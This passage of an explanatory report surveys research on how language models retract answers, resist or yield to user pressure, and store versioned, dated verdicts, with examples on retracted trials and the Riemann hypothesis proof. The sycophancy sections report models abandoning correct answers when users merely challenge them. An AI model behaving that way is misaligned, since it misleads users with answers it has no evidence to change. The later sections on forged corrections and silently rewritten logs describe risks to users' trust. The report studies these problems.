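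Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of these answers on one set of questions and 15% on another. Two other models, each with about 7 billion parameters, took back between 1.5% and 13%. When the models took back an answer, they were usually right to do so.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The models might internally represent an answer as wrong but not retract it, or they might represent it as true while writing it. Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate correct from incorrect answers to unrelated questions, then applied it just after each model's own answer. The probe was poor at telling which of these answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. The models mostly did not retract wrong answers that they represented as true at that moment, even though they contained the information needed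 to reject them.

The researchers then changed that internal state. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all answers, including many correct ones, while pushing it towards "correct" made them withdraw almost none. This was partly because a model that treats its answer as true often stops writing before reaching the fact that would expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced Llama to continue, raised its withdrawals from 26% to 57% on the first set of questions but made no real difference on the second.

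Fine-tuning raised Llama's rate to 85% and 90% on the two sets, but on the first set the share of its withdrawals that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The study left out reasoning models, which write out their working at length and often correct themselves. For models that answer quickly, the results suggest checking a claim with a separate question, such as whether a journal has retracted the paper behind it. The model may be able to answer that question correctly and still not use the answer when repeating the claim.

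### Evidence and pressure

Users often challenge an answer without offering evidence. A system might then withdraw a claim just because someone writes "Are you sure?", even though the public evidence hasn't changed. Researchers call this sycophancy, and developers try to train it out of their models.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured what else training against sycophancy removes. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note with the relevant facts. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers when challenged and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

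The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama's rate of giving in fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes from the note fell by 53.7 points. Training for both goals at once worked better, but the two still conflicted in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Ma and colleagues applied pressure to right answers and evidence to wrong ones, so their two rates come from different questions. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies both around a single claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. Guo and Cui give a model the case with new clinical evidence, with a demand from someone who wants that conclusion, with both, or with neither. To measure the effect of the evidence, they average the change it makes with the demand and the change it makes without it. They measure the effect of the demand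 in the same way.

They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 36 such cases, and a 12-billion-parameter model on some of them. Differences between models often changed with the answer format or the wording of the comparison prompt, which is a reason not to rank models on one such test. In some settings, telling a model to resist pressure made it move away from the conclusion the person wanted. That is also a mistake, because a manager's insistence on a claim is not evidence against it.

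Larger models show the same connection between yielding and updating. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four commercial models of undisclosed size on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 switched to the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user, and 27% of the time when it came from a supposedly trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between an unsupported opinion and a textbook. Sonnet 5's 98% is not a good result either, since the suggested answer was wrong for half of the questions.

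Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less willing to follow reliable sources. The models did not seem to agree with users just to please them, since they gave in about as often when the researchers told them that only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy consists largely of giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence. If so, a developer who makes a chatbot more stubborn may also make it slower to accept a retraction notice. When a user writes "the journal has retracted that paper," the system can check the claim, and a search would serve the user better than giving in or refusing.

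### Why one accuracy figure hides both failures

On the priority task without written reasons, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 4B had almost the same overall accuracy (58.6% and 58.8%), but they made different mistakes. Qwen3 14B only gave up answers it should have kept, while Gemma 3 4B made that mistake and the opposite one, keeping answers it should have given up, at similar rates. A developer could not tell from overall accuracy alone which problem to fix.

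Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for how the two failures combine when a user challenges an answer. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model then abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Lee tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3 4B had *a* = 66.0%, *c* = 43.2% and *k* = 13.6%, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. That gain hides the fact that the model abandoned right answers to about 9% of all the questions. With only 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer mistakes and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look worse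 at reconsidering than it is.

The overall figure also depends on how often the answer should change. Park and colleagues used equal numbers of cases where it should and should not, but in the VITALITY study, about five in six meta-analyses had the same statistical significance without their retracted trials. With that mix, the average model on the priority task would score about 54%. A system that ignored every withdrawal would score 83%, despite being wrong every time a retraction changed the answer.

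## Prototype systems that version, date and withdraw their verdicts

A language model will often make mistakes if it has to work out afresh which claims a withdrawn trial supported. Developers can reduce this work by storing each verdict outside the model with its evidence and dates, and updating the verdict when the evidence changes. Several research prototypes do parts of this, but none does all of it, and their tests mostly use small or artificial collections of facts.

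### What a verdict record contains

A record needs at least nine fields. The example continues the case of the blood-pressure supplement, after a journal has retracted the first of its three trials:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that can be true or false | The supplement lowers blood pressure |
| Strength | How firmly the system asserts it | "Probably" (86%) |
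| Evidence | Each item, with its own weight | Trials 2 and 3, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2 |
| Evidence date | When the latest relevant item became public | 2 September 2026 (the retraction notice) |
| Validity interval | The period during which the claim holds | No start or end |
| Recording date | When the system adopted this version | 9 September 2026 |
| Status | Current, superseded, withdrawn or disputed | Current |
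| Superseding version | A link to the version that replaced this one | None |
| Reason | Why the system made this version | The journal retracted trial 1 for unreliable data |

The week between the evidence date and the recording date shows how long the system took to react. A working system would also need the date of the last check and links to any verdicts that depend on this one.

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a similar record for passages in a search index. The record has fields for the start and end of validity, creation and update dates, status, and links to earlier versions, later versions and dependent passages, but no field for the reason. In a test on invented company policies, the system's top result was right for 62% of the held-out questions, compared with 31% for a search by similarity alone.

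Xu's record also has a confidence score that halves every 30 days unless people use or approve the passage. A passage that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.11 after 90 days, and by then the system treats it as dormant. This decay may suit a note about a meeting room, but age alone is no evidence against a mathematical theorem.

### Two dates for every fact

Databases used to answer questions about the past often record two times for each fact. Valid time is when the fact held in the world, and transaction time is when someone recorded it. These two times correspond to the validity interval and the recording date.

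Suppose a system learned only on 8 August that Enrique Lores had replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO in March. If asked now who ran PayPal in May, it should answer Lores, but if asked what it would have told a user in May, it should answer Chriss. To get both answers right, it has to store both dates. With only the March date, it would seem to have known about Lores since March, and with only the August date, Lores would seem to have started in August.

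The two axes also help a system decide which old answers to correct, since an old answer needs no correction if its replacement covers only a later period.

Many prototypes record only one kind of date. *T-GRAG* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a single date to each fact it extracts from the carmaker Audi's annual reports. This separates deliveries in 2022 from deliveries in 2023. But if the 2023 report had corrected the 2022 figure, a single date could not show both the year the figure describes and the year Audi corrected it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared repository of AI test results, has separate fields for when a test ran and when someone created its record, though only the second is compulsory.

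### Has the Riemann hypothesis been proved?

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The table shows how a system that had last checked on 1 November could have recorded this:

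| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No correct proof is public | A correct proof is public | A correct proof is public |
| Strength | Flat | Qualified: "released, but others are still checking it" | Flat |
| Evidence | A search that found no accepted proof | The released files | The community's certificate |
| Evidence date | 1 November | 20 November | 21 November |
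| Validity interval | Until 20 November | From 20 November | From 20 November |
| Recording date | 1 November | 20 November | 21 November |
| Status | Superseded | Superseded | Current |
| Superseding version | Version 2 | Version 3 | None |
| Reason | Routine check | Alpöge released a proof | The community certified it |

On 1 November the system would have left the end date of version 1's validity interval open and filled it in later.

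Version 3 begins on 20 November, although the system recorded it on the 21st, because the proof was already correct when it became public on the 20th. The certificate gave the system the right to say without qualification that a correct proof had been public since that date.

It was reasonable to qualify the claim on the 20th because files can pass Lean's checks and still prove a different statement from the one people have in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled this out with two tools that compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis. They also report that dozens of people compiled the files and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

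A user who was told "no" on 1 November got a correct answer, so the system does not need to withdraw it. A system that still answered "no" on 22 November would have been wrong, even though it could have cited an official source. On that day 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese science news report, noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's million-dollar prize requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, so a verdict that relied on its list could stay at "no" for years. Whether Clay has accepted the proof is a separate claim and should have its own record.

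The question of whether the hypothesis is true should be treated the same way. On 1 November the right answer was "unknown", not "no". The hypothesis's validity interval has no start, because the hypothesis did not become true in November.

### A verdict that depends on another

In 1976 Gary Miller published a test of whether an odd number *n* is prime. It writes *n* − 1 as 2^*s* × *d*, where *d* is odd, and tries a series of bases *a*. A base passes if *a*^*d* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, or if one of *a*^*d*, *a*^(2*d*), *a*^(4*d*), …, *a*^(2^(*s*−1)*d*) leaves remainder *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, every base below *n* passes, so a single failure proves *n* is not prime.

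The difficulty is knowing how many bases to try. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every odd composite number *n* fails the test for some base below 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 bases. Without the hypothesis, nobody knew whether some composite number might pass them all. A careful system therefore had to state that the test is correct if the hypothesis holds.

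The generalised hypothesis extends Riemann's claim to all Dirichlet L-functions, of which his zeta function is the simplest. Version 3 of the Riemann verdict is therefore not enough to change the verdict on Miller's test. Alpöge's files prove both hypotheses, but Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the community's certificate still covered only the original one on 26 November.

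A system that stretched the certificate to cover both would commit what *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) calls standing substitution, which is using a genuine but limited check to justify a stronger claim. The missing evidence came from checks described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), which also cover the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Those checks finished on 21 November without errors. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker accepted the theorems.

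From that day, a system could record that Miller's test is unconditionally correct, citing Rubinstein's checks as the evidence. But plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page written after the release, still rates the effect on primality testing "It depends", on the grounds that the generalised hypothesis would have to hold.

A system that follows dependencies can also link the wrong records if it matches them by name. Miller called his assumption the extended Riemann hypothesis, but Naru News notes that usage varies. Some mathematicians reserve "extended" for a further generalisation that this proof does not cover. A dependency link should therefore point to an exact statement.

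Other verdicts on related subjects should stay as they were. Many people asked what the proof means for the security of encryption, and the short answer in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, is "nothing at all". The verdict that a fast and certain test for primes exists also stands, because three Indian computer scientists found one in 2002 that needs no unproved hypothesis.

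### Finding the right version

A record is useful only if the system retrieves the right version of it. Ordinary search often fails at this because successive versions of a page are worded almost identically. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the programming library PyTorch, which added a setting called "bias" to one component in version 2.1. If someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the correct answer is that version 2.0 has no such setting, but ordinary retrieval ranks the 2.0 page last of seven because that page never mentions it.

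VersionRAG labels every passage with its document and version. A language model identifies which version a question concerns, and the system then searches only passages with that label. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences. It uses them to answer questions such as "When did this feature appear?", because often no page states the answer and the only evidence is that one version describes the feature while the previous version doesn't.

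The researchers asked 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended UK acts. With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, the accuracy was:

| System | Software | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| A system that organises facts by date | 52.1% | 32.2% |
| VersionRAG without stored differences | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Most of the gain came from the version labels. An ordinary database with a version filter scored 85.5% on software, about the same as VersionRAG without stored differences on the same index (86.1%), so a developer could get much of the benefit with little work. Dates are a poor substitute for version labels because software versions aren't always released in order. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. This is a reason to store an explicit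 link between each version and its successor.

Archives often have gaps. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the system named the exact version in which an unannounced change occurred for 19.6% of the questions, down from 82.2%. But in 85.0% of cases it still correctly placed the change between two of the remaining versions. A system with such gaps has the right to say, for example, that a change occurred between versions 3.10 and 3.13, but not that it occurred in 3.13.

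A language model wrote the test questions from the same documents, and most of them were designed to require version information, so the 94.4% is not an estimate for everyday questions. VersionRAG also assumes a single line of versions, although many projects maintain several at once. It handles one version replacing another but not the dates between which each was valid, so it doesn't work out when an amended law came into force.

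Research papers can also change between versions. Xu reports VersionRAG's result as 90%, against 58% for ordinary retrieval, but those figures come from an earlier version of the VersionRAG paper, and Stuhlmann and colleagues have since replaced them. Naming the version would make Xu's citation easier to check.

### Following the links between memories

*PACMI* applies Doyle's idea of recorded reasons to a chatbot's long-term memory. Each memory has one of four states:

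- active, so the system can rely on it now;
- needs verification, because something that supported it has changed;
- historical only, for questions about the past;
- superseded, because newer evidence has replaced it.

In one example, the news that a hotel is sold out supersedes an earlier memory about it. A claim that this memory supported then needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical. Another memory with similar wording stays active because it doesn't depend on the one that changed. A system that searched for related text would probably have downgraded that memory too.

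The researchers tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with a question about the present, one about the past and one based on the false premise that the old information was still correct. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best of five alternatives. The whole difference came from the false-premise questions, where the scores were 97% and 71%. Before answering, PACMI checks whether the question relies on a superseded memory, and if so it gives the model both the old fact and the new one. Without this check, overall accuracy fell to 83%.

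Following the dependency links mattered less. Turning it off raised errors from 3 to 11 in 300 answers, which could be chance (*p* = 0.057). But each case had only six old memories and the system retrieved up to five items, so the new evidence usually reached the model anyway. The links would probably matter more in a store of thousands of verdicts.

One alternative in the comparison used a language model to rewrite old memories in place. It did as well as PACMI on questions about the present but answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because rewriting had destroyed the information needed to answer them.

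Human annotators supplied all the dependency links, which are much harder to find in ordinary text, as the two Riemann hypotheses show. The test also included no claim with more than one source of support. Under its rules, PACMI would flag a claim that had lost one of its five supporting trials, and would mark as historical any recommendation based on it before anyone had checked the other four.

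When an item changes, PACMI's and Xu's links can also only downgrade whatever depends on it. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis were proved, they could flag the old, conditional verdict on Miller's test, but something else would have to write the stronger one. Doyle's program can both flag the old verdict and write the new one.

### Choosing how strongly to assert

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a layer of software that sits on top of a language model and decides how firmly to word each answer. It uses the source of the claim and the system's confidence in it:

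| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Decline | Hedge heavily | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Hedge heavily | Hedge lightly | Assert |
| An inference | Decline | Hedge heavily | Hedge lightly |
| The user | Hedge heavily | Hedge lightly | Hedge lightly |

The confidence is either the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer or the share of eight further attempts in which it gave the same answer, whichever is lower.

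In 120 scripted conversations about capital cities and continents, the layer cut a small model's (0.5 billion weights) confident false answers from 8.7% to 1.8%. The model also answered fewer questions with the layer, 83.3% instead of 92.5%. The layer failed four of the seven checks that Cochinescu had specified. For example, when the layer ignored the source of a claim, confident false answers rose only to 3.1%, less than the check required.

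Some of the caution was misplaced. Of the lightly hedged answers, 97% were correct, and most were simple inferences, such as which continent a capital is on. A blanket rule against asserting inferences would also stop a system from stating without hedging that Miller's test is correct.

When Cochinescu measured confidence by word probabilities alone, a correct answer got firmer wording than an incorrect one only 41% of the time, counting ties as half, which is below the 50% expected by chance. With repeated attempts alone, the figure was 66%. The test used only 60 facts, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for either figure.

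The layer logs changes to its stored beliefs, and it may say "I was wrong" only if the log contains a matching change. All 42 changes that it flagged as acknowledged had such an entry, as the design guarantees. Of the 197 changes it accepted, 155 added facts that it had not stored before, so it had nothing to take back. It admitted being wrong for 31 of the rest. In the other 11, a retrieved document overturned a stored belief, and the layer gave its new answer without mentioning the change.

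Ten of the 31 admissions had the opposite fault. In each, the layer said it had been wrong to make a claim that it had not made earlier in that conversation. To withdraw claims accurately, a system therefore needs a log of what it told each user as well as a log of what it believed.

### Correcting a record without deleting it

*Every Eval Ever* holds results for more than 22,000 AI models. Because other researchers base analyses on these results, no one may change a record after it has been accepted. To fix a small error, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a brief reason, but they keep it so that others can still reproduce earlier analyses.

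Conflicting results can both be valid. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 on a well-known benchmark with one testing program and 48.8 with another. The repository keeps both results and shows which program produced each. If the parties dispute a record, the maintainers mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite a new result, but they don't decide which valid test was the right one.

This is a good model for an archive, but a chatbot usually has to give its user an answer. It could still report both scores and explain why they differ. The "disputed" mark also goes in an optional field for extra details, so a program that reads only the main fields could miss it. Batzner and colleagues present the rules as a proposal, because no dispute has yet tested them.

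### Reaching people who already have the answer

Changing a record does nothing for a user who read the old answer in March. There are three main ways to reach such people:

| Method | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notify users | People who got the answer from the system | Anyone they passed it on to |
| Public change log | Anyone who looks, and programs that check it | People who don't know they should look |
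| Correction at the next question | Users who return to the subject | Users who never ask again |

Notification comes closest to a proper withdrawal because it goes to the people to whom the system made the claim. It suits answers that someone may still be acting on, such as advice about a drug. A change log takes little work to maintain and serves everyone else, if each answer carries an identifier that someone who reads it in a memo, for example, can look up. Correcting an answer when the user next asks a question interrupts nobody, and PACMI's check for false assumptions shows that a system can do this well in simple cases. However, a patient who is still taking a drug on the system's advice may have no reason to ask again, and would then miss the correction.

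A provider could notify users of changed verdicts without keeping a central record of who asked what, which would include private questions about illness or debt. A user's app could store the identifiers of the verdicts it received, download the public list of changes and look for matches on the device. Users who delete their conversations would not be notified, though they could still look up an identifier they had copied.

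Users would also stop reading notices if they received too many. plusbeauxjours counts hundreds of theorems that no longer need the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so a system that announced every dependent change would send hundreds of notices after one proof. The validity interval makes most of these unnecessary, because someone who was told in October that Miller's test is correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds was told something true. For answers that were wrong, a lower threshold for withdrawing than for asserting prevents repeated reversals, and the system can reserve individual notices for errors that could do harm.

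Forged corrections are a more serious danger, because someone who can change a shared verdict can mislead everyone who asks. Cochinescu's layer accepted 42% of the false corrections that users offered, mostly about facts it had not yet stored. It also let users overwrite any belief with confidence below 0.75, even when a retrieved document contradicted the user. A user's correction should not change what the system tells other people unless the system can check the evidence itself.

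Strictness can also block true corrections. When users tried to correct beliefs already stored in the layer, it rejected 112 of 131 false corrections but also 15 of 27 true ones. A rejected correction is still a useful tip, so the system could log it and search for evidence instead of discarding it.

The last problem is that a provider can silently overwrite a wrong answer. A user who acted on it then cannot show what the system told them, and nobody can count the provider's mistakes. Jing, who writes about AI-generated interpretations in the humanities, warns that a text can be accepted when nobody is left to give reasons for it, revise it or withdraw it. Jing therefore wants public requirements for revision and for identifying who is responsible. For a verdict, this means keeping the old versions and naming the organisation responsible for it.

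A provider can remove private or dangerous text from a permanent record and keep the identifier, dates and reason for the removal, much as journals do when they remove an article.

A provider that controls its own log could also rewrite it, and this is hard to rule out afterwards. In Cochinescu's experiment, for example, the thresholds for the main tests first appeared in the project's public history together with the results, so outsiders have only Cochinescu's word that the thresholds were set before the results. For a later test, Cochinescu stored the plan in a separate, earlier entry. A provider could go further by depositing a copy of its log with an outside archive every day, so that anyone could check the date each entry was recorded.
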